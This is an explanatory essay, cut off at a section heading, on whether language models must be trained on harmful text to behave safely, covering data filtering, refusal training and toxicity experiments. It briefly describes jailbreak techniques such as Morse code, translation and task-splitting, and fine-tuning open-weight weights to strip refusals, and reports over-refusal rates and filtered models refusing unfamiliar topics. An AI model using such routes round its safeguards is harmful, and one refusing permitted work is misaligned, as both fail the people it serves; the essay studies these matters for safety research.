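# The argument that safe AI behavior requires knowledge of harmful content

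## How language models learn about harm, and what safe behavior asks of them

Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether a language model has to learn about harmful content before it can behave safely. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. It learns to do this from enormous quantities of writing, much of it from the web, which includes insults, threats and scams as well as scientific papers that could help someone make a weapon. Some researchers think a model must have learned about toxicity, manipulation and abuse before it can refuse, moderate or explain them. Others think the safest model is one that never learned the dangerous material. Both groups talk about what a model "knows", but that word covers several different abilities, which are easier to tell apart once we see how a model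 learns.

### Two documents on their way into a model

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of writing, called a corpus. The training program compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage with the actual token, then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make that token more likely next time. The weights are the numbers that determine what the model writes. Fine-tuning, the second stage, is further training on a smaller set of examples. Claude Opus 5, which the company Anthropic released in July 2026, learned from more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Some of that text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

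Suppose such an archive contains two pages. On the first, a forum user answers a woman's remark about a local election with a string of slurs and says they hope somebody will beat her up. The second is a virology paper on how an influenza virus adapts to a new host.

Either page may never reach the model, because developers can filter the corpus, removing chosen material before pretraining begins. Companies seldom explain how they do this, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one filter step by step. A program first searches each document for terms typical of writing about biological threats. Documents with fewer than two such terms, more than 90 percent of the total, go straight into the corpus. The virology paper would almost certainly contain more, so it would go to a classifier, a small model that sorts texts into categories, trained partly on papers labeled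 by experts. The classifier estimates how likely the paper is to concern biological threats, and the program discards it if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. For most of pretraining, though, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, 8.42 percent of the total. That setting would remove the virology paper for its vocabulary alone, along with a good deal of harmless biology.

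Other developers have excluded different material. For gpt-oss, a pair of models from 2025, OpenAI reused filters from an earlier model to catch material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets by about half. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA rather than language, left out a whole category of data, the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi).

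The forum post poses a different problem, because its offending words also appear on pages that few people would want to remove. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) call a page Toxic if it promotes harm and Topical if it discusses harm neutrally, as a news report or a suicide-prevention article does. They found that Toxic pages make up 2.1 to 4.1 percent of large web corpora, and Topical pages 3.4 to 10.6 percent. A filter based on a list of bad words confuses the two. Their classifier caught 81 percent of the Toxic pages in a test, but only 44 percent of those in the hate and violence category, which includes the forum post. Another AI model labeled the test pages, so these figures measure agreement between the two models as much as accuracy. Even so, the post has a fair chance of getting past a fairly carefully designed filter.

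Suppose the forum post and the virology paper both stay in the training data. No single page changes the weights very much. The forum post is one of a great many similar posts, and from them the model gets better at predicting how abuse continues, how other users object to it, and what a moderator writes before closing the thread. The virology paper may be one of only a few sources for a particular finding. Toxicity is a style-like behavior, a way of responding that needs no precise facts. The finding is closer to hazardous knowledge, meaning precise information or skill that would help someone cause serious harm. The two may also differ in how much data, computation and expertise it takes to restore them to a model that lacks them.

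Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse anything. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five early models the first halves of sentences from the web and collected 25 continuations of each. Even when the opening was innocuous, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was between 44 and 60 percent, depending on the model. Their scoring tool counted a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion, so a toxic continuation could be much milder than the forum post.

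Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. For this stage, developers collect requests that resemble the two pages, which need not appear in their original form. One request asks for a reply that will drive the woman off the forum, and another asks for the changes that would help the virus spread. Such requests, which imitate what a malicious or careless user might ask, are called red-team data. In the most common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If people rate refusals highest often enough, the model develops a habit of turning down harmful requests, called trained refusal.

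The contents of the virology paper may still be stored in the model's weights after all this. A blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's filtering study, gives the example of a model that does not know how to make a bomb, which is unlikely to help a bomber even if it never refuses. A model trained to refuse, but on unfiltered data, may instead know the instructions and decline to give them.

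Users can sometimes get around a refusal with a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it learned to refuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists several that have worked, including writing the request in Morse code or Swahili and splitting a dangerous task into innocent-looking parts. Many current models resist most of these, but people keep finding new ones.

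An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and change. After releasing them, the developer cannot recall the copies and can see little of what people do with them.

Weight tampering means changing a model's weights, usually by fine-tuning, to undo a safeguard. OpenAI warned that determined attackers could tamper with gpt-oss's weights to bypass its refusals. To see how dangerous the larger gpt-oss model could become, OpenAI fine-tuned copies of it as an attacker might. If virology has been well filtered out of a model's training data, an attacker who removes the model's refusals still has to supply that knowledge.

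### Five things that "knowing about harm" can mean

A person or a model that "knows about harm" may be able to recognize it, for example by telling a threat from a joke or a scam from an offer. A further ability is explaining why something is harmful, including who gets hurt and how. Refusing to help is a matter of conduct. Knowing about harm may also mean having the specific information a harm requires, such as an address, a password or a laboratory method. Where the harm consists of words, it may mean being able to write the threat or the slur.

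Recognizing a threat, explaining it, knowing the facts it contains, writing one and refusing to help with one don't always go together. Suppose a father receives the text message "Saw your daughter leaving school today. Nice blue coat. You still owe me." It contains no threatening word, but he recognizes the threat at once, even though he might struggle to tell a friend why a remark about a coat frightened him. A police officer could explain that the sender has shown he watches the child and has tied this to a debt. The school secretary knows all the facts in the message but has never threatened anyone, while a novelist who knows none of them could write a nastier version. A thirteen-year-old could copy a threat from a film and be astonished when the police called. A print-shop clerk who reads no English will refuse to print the message if the shop has a rule against printing unsigned letters.

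Researchers test these abilities in different ways, so how to interpret an experiment depends on which ability it measured. To test recognition, they can ask a model to label messages, or train a probe, a simple classifier that checks whether the information is present in the model's internal activity. (A probe is different from a safety classifier, which is a separate model that labels requests, answers or documents as harmful or harmless.) For refusal, they report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model fulfills. For production, toxicity scores like those of Gehman and colleagues measure how readily a model produces toxic text, which is slightly different from whether it can. Explanation has no such convenient score, because someone has to read each explanation and judge its quality.

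Tests of factual knowledge are less reliable than they look. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 percent on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on biology related to biological weapons, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. For one version of the test, they removed every question that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone.

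### What a safe model has to do

Safe behavior also involves more than refusal, which gets most of the attention. People bring chatbots many other situations where harm is a concern, and these require different abilities.

| Task | Example | What it seems to need |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | A man asks for a message that will scare his former wife | Refusing, and usually recognizing |
| Moderating | A forum wants to know which of a thousand posts break its rules | Recognizing, and explaining when a user appeals |
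| Warning | A pensioner pastes in an "investment offer" and asks how to pay | Recognizing and explaining |
| Supporting victims | A woman says her partner reads her phone and tells her she imagines it | Recognizing, explaining and some facts, such as how phone tracking works |
| Answering honest questions | A nurse asks how a virus passes between patients | Holding the facts, and recognizing the rare question that is a cover for something else |

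The entry for refusing includes the word "usually" because a model that refused every request would never help with a threat. Such a model would also be useless, so developers test both whether a model refuses harmful requests and whether it helps with legitimate ones. Anthropic (2026) gave Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026, 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused one legitimate request (0.33 percent). It had more trouble with computer security, where it refused 84.3 percent of requests that broke the company's rules, such as writing malware, and helped with 98.9 percent of sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Refusing selectively seems to require a model to recognize harmful requests, though perhaps only by what they tend to look like.

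Supporting victims is the hardest of the five tasks to test, and published results cover only peripheral parts of it. In Anthropic's tests on disordered eating, Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through the company's developer API, gave harmless responses to 95.64 percent of requests that could feed the disorder, such as ways to hide how little one eats. It refused none of the benign questions, some of which were about treatment and recovery. These rates don't measure whether a frightened or ashamed person would have found the answers helpful.

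The table's last column does not include producing harmful text. That happens earlier, because people or models have to write many of the sample threats and slurs used in refusal training and safety classifiers.

Facts matter most for answering honest questions, but people with very different intentions can ask the same question. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a user asking about the key weaknesses of national strategies for responding to biological threats. The answer could help a health official repair those weaknesses or an attacker exploit them, and a model without the facts can help neither. However, the facts do not have to be in the model's weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put the summary of a relevant paper into the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about it far better than they could from memory. They suggest that a company that keeps its weights private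 could use this approach by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology.

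## The case for exposure and the case for ignorance, premise by premise

Researchers disagree about whether a model's training data should include harmful text. Most of their reasoning appears in passing, in papers on other topics, blog posts or forum comments. Numbering the premises makes it easier to see which steps an experiment could test.

### The argument for exposure

1. To behave safely, a model has to tell harmful requests and text from harmless ones.
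2. To tell them apart, it needs an internal representation of harm, meaning a pattern in its internal activity that differs between the two and affects what it writes.
3. A model gets this representation only, or best, from harmful text.
4. Therefore, developers who want a safe model must train it on harmful text.

The conclusion depends on whether harmful text is the only source of the representation or just the best one. If it is the only source, a developer who keeps all of it away from a model can never make that model safe. If it is the best source, a filtered model might still recognize harm well enough, or catch up with some extra fine-tuning. The developer then has a reason to include harmful text but doesn't have to, and must weigh that reason against anything bad the model picks up from it. A developer who accepts that harmful text is the best source could also still filter out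 nine-tenths of the abuse on the web, because that premise doesn't establish how much of it a model needs.

The words "harmful text" cause more trouble. A forum post full of slurs is harmful text, while a moderator's explanation of why the post broke the rules is text about harm. Mendu and colleagues drew much the same line between Toxic and Topical pages. It is easy to slide from one to the other, because a model that had never read anything about racism would plausibly be bad at recognizing it. That doesn't show that the model has to read racist pamphlets. If text about harm is enough, a developer could remove the Toxic pages, keep the Topical ones and lose nothing that matters for safety. (In practice the two overlap, since a decent article about online abuse will quote some of it.)

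The conclusion also leaves open when in training the model should be exposed to harmful text. Refusal training already includes requests for threats and slurs, so someone could accept the whole argument and still filter harmful text out of the pretraining corpus.

In simple cases, an AI can behave safely without being able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. A chatbot that can only look up train times, for example, needs no concept of a threat. But it is hard to imagine how a general assistant could be safe without this ability, because it would have to help a woman whose partner reads her phone, and turn away the partner, without distinguishing their requests.

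The need for an internal representation is easier to doubt. If a model sorted requests accurately but probes found no trace of the distinction in its activity, that would be evidence against the need, although the researchers might have used the wrong probe. A separate safety classifier could also do the sorting. The chatbot would then not need the representation, but the classifier would, and it would need training data to learn it. A model might also refuse for a reason that has little to do with harm. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, suggest that a filtered model can learn to refuse questions on a topic because the topic is unfamiliar.

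A single model that could recognize harmful text without ever having read any would refute the claim that exposure is the "only" way to learn to recognize it. Such a model is difficult to produce, because filters miss some harmful text and models can learn from small amounts. Rathi and Radford recall that researchers could get some basic French out of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, even though it learned from English pages containing only the occasional French phrase. A defender of the "only" claim can therefore always attribute a model's ability to text the filter missed. The claim that exposure is the "best" way is easier to test. Researchers can train two models that differ only in how much harmful text they read, give both the same fine-tuning, and compare how well they recognize harm. If the filtered model does as well, the "best" claim is wrong, at least for that kind of harm.

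### From a rude chatbot to Llama 2

An early version of the argument came from Facebook researchers who wanted to make a chatbot less offensive. The usual solution was a separate safety classifier that checked both sides of the conversation. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, pointed out that anyone who downloaded the chatbot could leave the classifier out. They thought that in the long term a chatbot "should understand what it is saying is unsafe".

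Xu and colleagues could see the appeal of filtering pretraining data, because a model with only its fine-tuning data cleaned could still use offensive language it had learned in pretraining. But a model never trained on such language might respond to it badly. Chatbots of the time often copied users' words and tended to agree with them, so a chatbot without this exposure might repeat an insult or go along with it. Users were likely to supply the insults, too. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that one in ten conversations with a chatbot may include unprovoked abuse from the human.

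Their remedy was to keep the offensive messages but substitute a safe reply, such as a change of subject, wherever a classifier flagged the message or its reply as offensive. In one example, someone says with an expletive that a man is ugly, and the original reply, "So are you!", is replaced with a suggestion to chat about paddleboarding. The insult remains in the model's input, but the model is trained to write only the harmless reply. The 2020 argument therefore supports only showing a model abuse as something to respond to, not training it to predict the next word of the abuse, as ordinary pretraining does.

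Rathi and Radford trace the worry to J. Wu's blog post *Filtering vs finetuning* (2021). Wu proposed treating pretraining as "learning knowledge" and fine-tuning as "learning behavior". Suppose a user asks for an essay defending a racist thesis. A developer could remove racist documents from the corpus and hope the model writes a poor essay. Wu preferred to leave them in and use fine-tuning to teach the model to argue against the thesis. In an analogy Wu called very imperfect, parents who want an anti-racist child should teach the child about racism and how to combat it, instead of sheltering the child from it.

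The analogy conflates harmful text with text about harm. Parents who teach a child about racism don't usually give the child racist literature, but Wu proposed keeping all the racist training data.

Rathi and Radford cite Wu's post for the idea that a model might have to know about something undesirable to refuse it, but Wu's main complaint was that filtering lets developers avoid deciding how they want the model to behave. Wu also expected filtering to work less well over time. Better models would work out what a racist essay was meant to do even if they had never read anything similar, and would need fewer fine-tuning examples to learn the desired response. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the claim that models can learn to represent harm only from harmful text, because a model able to infer how to write a racist essay could presumably infer how to recognize one. Wu did not claim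 to know what developers should do at the time, and agreed that pretraining data needed improvement.

Meta applied a practical version of the argument to Llama 2, a family of open-weight models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the company chose not to scrub toxic text from the corpus, partly so that people could adapt the models to more tasks, including hate speech detection. Aggressive filtering also risks accidentally removing some demographic groups from the data. Meta's researchers observed, too, that models trained on less heavily filtered text needed fewer examples to become reasonably safe. These points support the claim that exposure is the best route to safe behavior, without showing that it is the only one. However, the researchers warned that the base models would need further safeguards before deployment, and speculated that the light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did not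 beat other models on toxicity.

### The argument for ignorance

The opposing argument found a clear advocate in Stephen Casper, later one of the two lead authors of *Deep Ignorance*. In December 2023, Casper (2023), in *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs*, argued that a model used where the stakes are high should know what it needs for the job and nothing more. He was writing on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Jailbreaks and further fine-tuning kept bringing back abilities that developers had tried to train away. Casper's explanation was that fine-tuning rewards or penalizes only what a model writes, so the model can stop showing an ability without losing it. The argument goes roughly like this:

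1. Nobody can extract from a model what it never learned.
2. People can undo trained refusal, either with a jailbreak or by weight tampering.
3. A model does not learn dangerous material that its developer removed from the corpus.
4. Therefore, developers should remove the material before pretraining.

The claim that nobody can extract what a model never learned is close to true by definition. If a filtered model gave the correct steps for making a weapon, and nobody had supplied them, we would conclude that it had learned them somewhere or worked them out. But filtering protects less than the claim suggests, because a user can still paste a filtered-out paper into the prompt. O'Brien, who researches filtering, warns in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a series of brief forum posts, that filtering alone cannot make open-weight models safe, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.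 The claim is even weaker for toxicity, because a model doesn't need stored facts to repeat a slur that a user has just typed.

The premise "People can undo trained refusal" would be false if a model held dangerous knowledge and kept refusing to share it under every attack. No experiment could fully establish that, since someone may always invent another attack. A more serious difficulty is that people can also undo ignorance. An attacker can fine-tune a filtered open-weight model on the material its developer removed. The argument therefore depends on whether teaching a model the missing knowledge takes more data, computation and expertise than removing a refusal. If both took about the same, filtering would offer no advantage against tampering. When a company keeps its weights private, outsiders cannot tamper with them unless they steal them, and jailbreaks become the main concern.

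The case for ignorance assumes, often without stating it, that a model does not learn what its developer removed. Casper himself had doubts about this, because he thought models could probably learn to do bad things from data that looks benign. For example, a commenter called aog suggested that a model might learn to carry out cyberattacks or help someone acquire biological weapons from ordinary textbooks on computer science and biology. Rathi and Radford also raise the possibility that very capable models could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples a filter misses. Wu's prediction about racist essays supports the same doubt. If models become much better at working out what they have not read, both the case for ignorance and the strict version of the case for exposure become weaker.

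Researchers can test whether knowledge is really absent from a model. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes a test that Fabien Roger developed with Aghyad Deeb for models whose developers had tried to remove facts after training. Researchers fine-tune the model on some of the facts that should be missing and see whether it gets better at the others. The fine-tuning makes the model more likely to attempt an answer. The facts have to be independent, so that learning some does not reveal the rest. If the model improves on facts left out of the fine-tuning, it probably contained them before the fine-tuning began. If a filtered model improved in this way, that would be evidence that removing the documents had not removed the knowledge.

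Casper described training a model from scratch on carefully chosen text so that it learned nothing else. This amounts to a whitelist, which is stricter than most later filters. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built was closer to a blacklist. A whitelist makes it more believable that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge, but it also removes far more that is useful. Casper worried that models trained this way might not be smart enough for many of the jobs people want them to do.

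Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the benefits of filtering outweigh its drawbacks. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes filtering as "a blunt instrument". A company that wanted one model for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another without advanced virology would have to train both, which is prohibitively expensive for the largest models. Some dangerous abilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly. If filtering removed a great deal of ordinary biology but only a little dangerous knowledge, that would be a good reason to reject the conclusion.

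Some companies have acted on the argument anyway. OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, and Anthropic has run experiments on removing information about weapons. It is hard to know how many others do the same. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for *Deep Ignorance*, complains in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the companies are "incredibly secretive" about it.

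### The rabbit on LessWrong

In his post, Casper suggested removing from models both facts, such as the steps for making a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty or manipulation. MiguelDev argued for exposure in the comments, asking how models that did not know the ideas behind harmful information would protect themselves from bad actors, human or artificial. A model taught only harmless information, MiguelDev wrote, "will become a rabbit, incapable of protecting itself from all sorts of predators".

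The image of the rabbit and the fox is memorable, but it is not a very good comparison. Rabbits are rather good at noticing foxes but have no means of fighting them. A chatbot dealing with a scammer only has to notice the scam and decline, so the question is whether noticing it depends on having read the scammer's material.

Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, replied that developers could avoid the problem with conditional pretraining. They would keep examples of good and bad behavior in the corpus, label them, and have the finished model imitate only the good ones. Finding the bad examples is most of the work in either case, so labeling them should take little more effort than deleting them. RogerDearnaley cited a 2023 paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, as evidence that this worked better than filtering. MiguelDev was open to the idea but objected that the experiments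 used a version of GPT-2 with only 124 million parameters, and wanted to see the method tried on a model with at least 7 billion.

MiguelDev also offered evidence from an informal test, in which a larger version of GPT-2 learned to repeat a shutdown instruction better than GPT-Neo, another early model. MiguelDev credited the harmful text in GPT-2's training data, but different organizations built the two models from different corpora, so the result could have many other explanations. MiguelDev also tried to shift the burden of proof, holding that a mixture of safe and harmful data was ideal until someone gave a sound argument that removing all the harmful data helps a model defend itself. A supporter of ignorance could answer that a model without dangerous knowledge has less to defend.

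In a separate comment, RogerDearnaley favored filtering out the small proportion of facts that are truly dangerous and supplying them to authorized users when necessary. But he wanted models to keep an understanding of dishonesty so that they could be suspicious of, for example, users who invent a dead grandmother to win sympathy for a forbidden request. He argued that recognizing deceit and practicing it are separate but overlapping skills, and he found it hard to see how a filter could remove one without the other. A third commenter, Thomas Kwa, added that some abilities are neither facts nor tendencies. Programming ability, for example, does not reduce to a list of facts, yet a developer might want to remove it. Casper agreed and revised his post to include skills.

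Two 2025 papers, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini et al.) and *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li et al.), revived the case for exposure with experiments on toxic and other harmful text. In response, O'Brien et al. drew a distinction much like the one in the LessWrong comments. They speculated that models may need exposure to resist harmful tendencies, but not to remain ignorant of precise scientific knowledge.

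If that division holds, a developer can accept both arguments by keeping the insults and removing the weapons science. The arguments still conflict when a model needs the hazardous facts themselves to recognize a harm. Suppose a man asks a model to turn a handwritten list of chemicals into a purchase order, and the chemicals are ingredients for a nerve agent. A model that never learned the chemistry cannot tell him how to combine them, but it also cannot recognize what the list is for, so it will format the order. A supporter of ignorance can reply that the man could have typed the order himself, while a supporter of exposure will point out that a model that recognized the list could have refused.

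## Whether recognizing harm requires having read harmful text

The case for exposure rests on the premise that a model learns its internal representation of harm only, or best, from harmful text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this fairly directly by pretraining small models on ordinary web text plus varying amounts of 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, and then examining the models' internal activity. They expected the forum posts to help because of a theory about what happens to concepts that rarely appear in a model's training data.

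### Crowded directions

While a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. Concepts often correspond to directions in that space. For example, the further the point lies in the "French" direction, the more strongly it indicates French text. A model has to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, so the directions cannot all be at right angles.

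Crowding makes it harder to read or change a single concept. If the direction for toxicity lay close to the direction for cooking, recipes would register as slightly toxic, and suppressing toxicity would also make the model worse at recipes. Li and colleagues suspected that in a model trained on clean text, the direction for toxicity would similarly overlap with those for more common, unrelated concepts.

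They defined a measure of the problem, which they call entanglement. Give each concept's direction a length of one, and write vᵢ for the direction of concept i. Its entanglement is

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every other concept j.

For directions of length one, vᵢ · vⱼ is the cosine of the angle between them, so a concept's entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept. It is 0 for a concept at right angles to all the rest and 1 for one that lies on the same line as another. The measure ignores the sign of the cosine because two opposite directions are as hard to change separately as two identical ones. Three directions spaced evenly in a plane each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them move close together, their entanglement rises toward 1, while the third's can fall almost to 0.

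Li and colleagues first tested the idea on a toy model with four layers and four dimensions. They trained it on data from three artificial sources, each of which cycled through the same four symbols in its own way. The network therefore had to represent 12 features as directions in four dimensions, where the largest overlap between any two cannot be less than 0.43. The researchers then reduced one source's share of the data and trained ten networks at each level. When the source was rare, its features were much more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply toward the others' average of about 0.8.

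Frequency seems to matter in real models too, at least for facts. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined when a simple linear formula could reproduce the step a model takes between paired items such as France and Paris. In the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo, an open model, the formula worked reliably for a type of fact once its pairs had appeared together about 4,000 times on average. The 7-billion-parameter version needed only about 1,000. Whether the appearances came early or late in training made no difference. These numbers don't carry over to toxicity, which is not a fact with a subject and an object. But the results suggest that a concept may need enough examples rather than as many as possible, and that larger models may need fewer.

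Entanglement may not always be bad. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words that occur in passages of Wikipedia. Overlap between two words' directions helped when the words tended to appear together, because "December" in a passage made it easier to reconstruct "Christmas". Li and colleagues measure the size of the largest overlap but not which concept it involves. A toxicity direction that overlaps with anger is probably much less of a problem than one that overlaps with cooking.

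### Adding 4chan to Olmo-1B

For the main experiment, Li and colleagues pretrained versions of Olmo-1B on a fixed amount of clean text from C4, a filtered collection of web pages, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent of the data. They trained two models on each mixture. When they asked the models whether statements were toxic, accuracy rose steadily with the share of 4chan posts.

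To look for the representation itself, the researchers trained probes on the models' attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in a text. Olmo-1B has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. Each probe classified statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated remarks about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people, as toxic or harmless. The researchers used 8,960 human-labeled statements and held back a fifth of them for testing.

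Probes on the model with 25 percent 4chan data were more accurate on average than probes on the model with none. The gain was statistically significant but small, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points, so the probe on an average head classified about 12 to 21 more of the 1,792 test statements correctly. The gain among the most accurate heads may matter more than the average, because the 4chan model had more heads that classified toxicity especially well, and a developer who wants to detect or suppress toxicity would use only those heads.

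Li and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. Both lists are noisy. The clean model's list includes "hate" and "fool" but also "WorldCat", a library catalog. Both lists also contain neutral names for groups, such as "Gay" in the clean model's and "Jews" in the 4chan model's, so the directions may partly mix abuse with the people it targets.

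The better heads seem to be useful. Li and colleagues used steering, which shifts the activity of the 30 best heads away from toxicity while the model writes. On ToxiGen prompts, weak steering cut the toxicity score of the model trained on 10 percent 4chan data from 49.50 to 16.25, while even strong steering only cut the clean model's score from 41.40 to 19.82. Beyond 10 percent 4chan data, the steered models' scores rose again but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

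These results fit the theory, but Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy network. A probe's accuracy shows how easily toxicity can be read from a head, and a concept can be easy to read while still overlapping with others. The 4chan model also trained on more text, which complicates the comparison, because adding 4chan to a fixed amount of clean text increased the total from 20.1 billion tokens to 25.7 billion. They did compare models after equal amounts of text, but only on a general knowledge exam, where the scores hardly differed.

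### Earlier evidence from filtering

Li and colleagues built on an experiment that removed toxic text instead of adding it. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 and on the Pile, another large public corpus. They filtered out documents that Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, rated above various thresholds, and then fine-tuned every model to identify toxic language. Models trained on more heavily filtered data generally did worse at this task.

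The size of the loss depended heavily on the test. The strictest filter on C4 lowered the score on ToxiGen from 91.1 to 90.2, about as small a change as the gain in Li and colleagues' probes. On the last round of DynaHate, a set of examples that people wrote to fool hate speech detectors, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. Exposure may therefore help most with disguised or unusual abuse, a benefit that an average over easier examples would hide. But the same filter on the Pile lowered the score on that test by only 2.8 points, and Longpre and colleagues could not afford to repeat their training runs, so the larger drop may be partly due to chance.

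Filtering also leaves less training data, which could make a model worse at everything. A filter that removed about 19 percent of the Pile for toxicity reduced the models' ability to identify toxic language, but removing a similar amount of code and mathematics did not, which suggests that the loss of data was not the main cause. This is only a rough control, because code has little in common with insulting language. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes a better one, in which the researchers removed every toxic sentence from a small corpus and, in a separate run, the same number of harmless sentences. General performance fell equally in both cases. They didn't test whether the models could still recognize toxicity, but the same design would work for that question.

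*Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) describes some older evidence from a model called HateBERT. Researchers created it by further training BERT, an early language model from Google, on 43 million tokens from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. HateBERT beat the original on three datasets of abusive language. The abusive text may have made the difference, but further training on ordinary Reddit comments might also have helped, since BERT had learned mostly from books and Wikipedia.

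### What else the filters remove

A filtered model that recognizes abuse less well did not necessarily need to read more abuse, because the filter may have removed other useful text too. Longpre and colleagues' strictest filter removed 39 percent of C4, more than nine times the largest share of harm-promoting pages that Mendu and colleagues found in any web corpus. Even allowing for different definitions of toxicity, most of what the filter removed cannot have been abuse.

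Some of the text that the filters removed was probably about the people whom abuse targets. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. Five were harm filters, either lists of offensive words or toxicity classifiers. One widely used list removed 2.3 percent of the mentions of Western men and 4.2 percent of those of Western women. With each of the five harm filters, a group of women lost the largest share of mentions, although the difference was tiny with Perspective API.

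The words that triggered the lists help explain this. The most frequent matches included "sex", "porn" and "nude" on one list, and "slave" and "blacks" on another. A list like the second would remove much of the text about the history of slavery.

Suppose a woman writes a blog post that quotes her former husband's threatening messages and explains what he meant by them and why she changed the locks. The post would be excellent training data for recognizing threats, but a filter might well delete it because of the quotations. If filters deleted many such posts, a filtered model could get worse at recognizing abuse mainly because its training data lacked victims' accounts.

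Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures are only indirect evidence of this. They counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database of mostly notable people and things, and few victims of abuse have one. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from the filters removing pornography.

In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students judge 500 sentences from Common Crawl. The students would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that a filter had flagged. That figure can't be applied to the web as a whole, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. The sample seems to include both first-person testimony and abuse. Testimony was a reason to keep 16 sentences,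 and hate speech or discrimination was a reason to remove 14. The filters had not necessarily flagged all 16 of the testimony sentences.

### "Only" and "best"

The claim that models can learn to recognize harm *only* from harmful text looks weak, at least as a reason to leave abuse in the pretraining corpus. Li and colleagues found a toxicity direction in their clean model, and steering with it halved the model's toxicity score. Longpre and colleagues' most heavily filtered model still scored 90.2 on ToxiGen after fine-tuning, and some models can recognize a topic that developers filtered out of their training data. None of these models was completely free of exposure, since Li and colleagues describe C4 as "(almost)" free of toxic text, and Longpre and colleagues' fine-tuning data included toxic examples. But if a little leftover toxic text or a fine-tuning dataset is enough for a model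 to learn to recognize harm, developers can still filter the pretraining corpus.

The claim that harmful text is the *best* source has more support. Adding abuse improved recognition a little, and removing documents that scored as toxic made it worse, sometimes by a lot. But the most detailed evidence comes from one small model and one forum, 4chan. Its users constantly discuss the same groups that appear in ToxiGen, so some of the gain may come from more text about those groups, or from more informal conversation, rather than from the abuse. A model that gets better at spotting slurs on 4chan may also still miss a politely worded investment scam.

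Most importantly, these experiments compared larger and smaller amounts of toxic text, but did not test text about harm as an alternative. A fairer test would train three models on the same clean corpus, adding an equal number of tokens of 4chan posts for the first, ordinary forum chat for the second, and victims' accounts, moderators' decisions and news reports about abuse for the third. If the third model recognized toxicity as well as the first, harmful text would not be the best source of that ability.

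For toxicity in the largest models, the answer may not matter much in practice, because a lot of toxic text may remain in their training data even after filtering. Suppose a developer filters 10 trillion tokens of web text, of which 2.1 to 4.1 percent is toxic, and the filter catches 81 percent of the toxic text, as Mendu and colleagues' classifier did in their test. If toxic pages are about as long as other pages, roughly 40 to 80 billion tokens of toxic text would remain. Li and colleagues' models were trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens in total.

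## Whether reading harmful text makes a model behave harmfully

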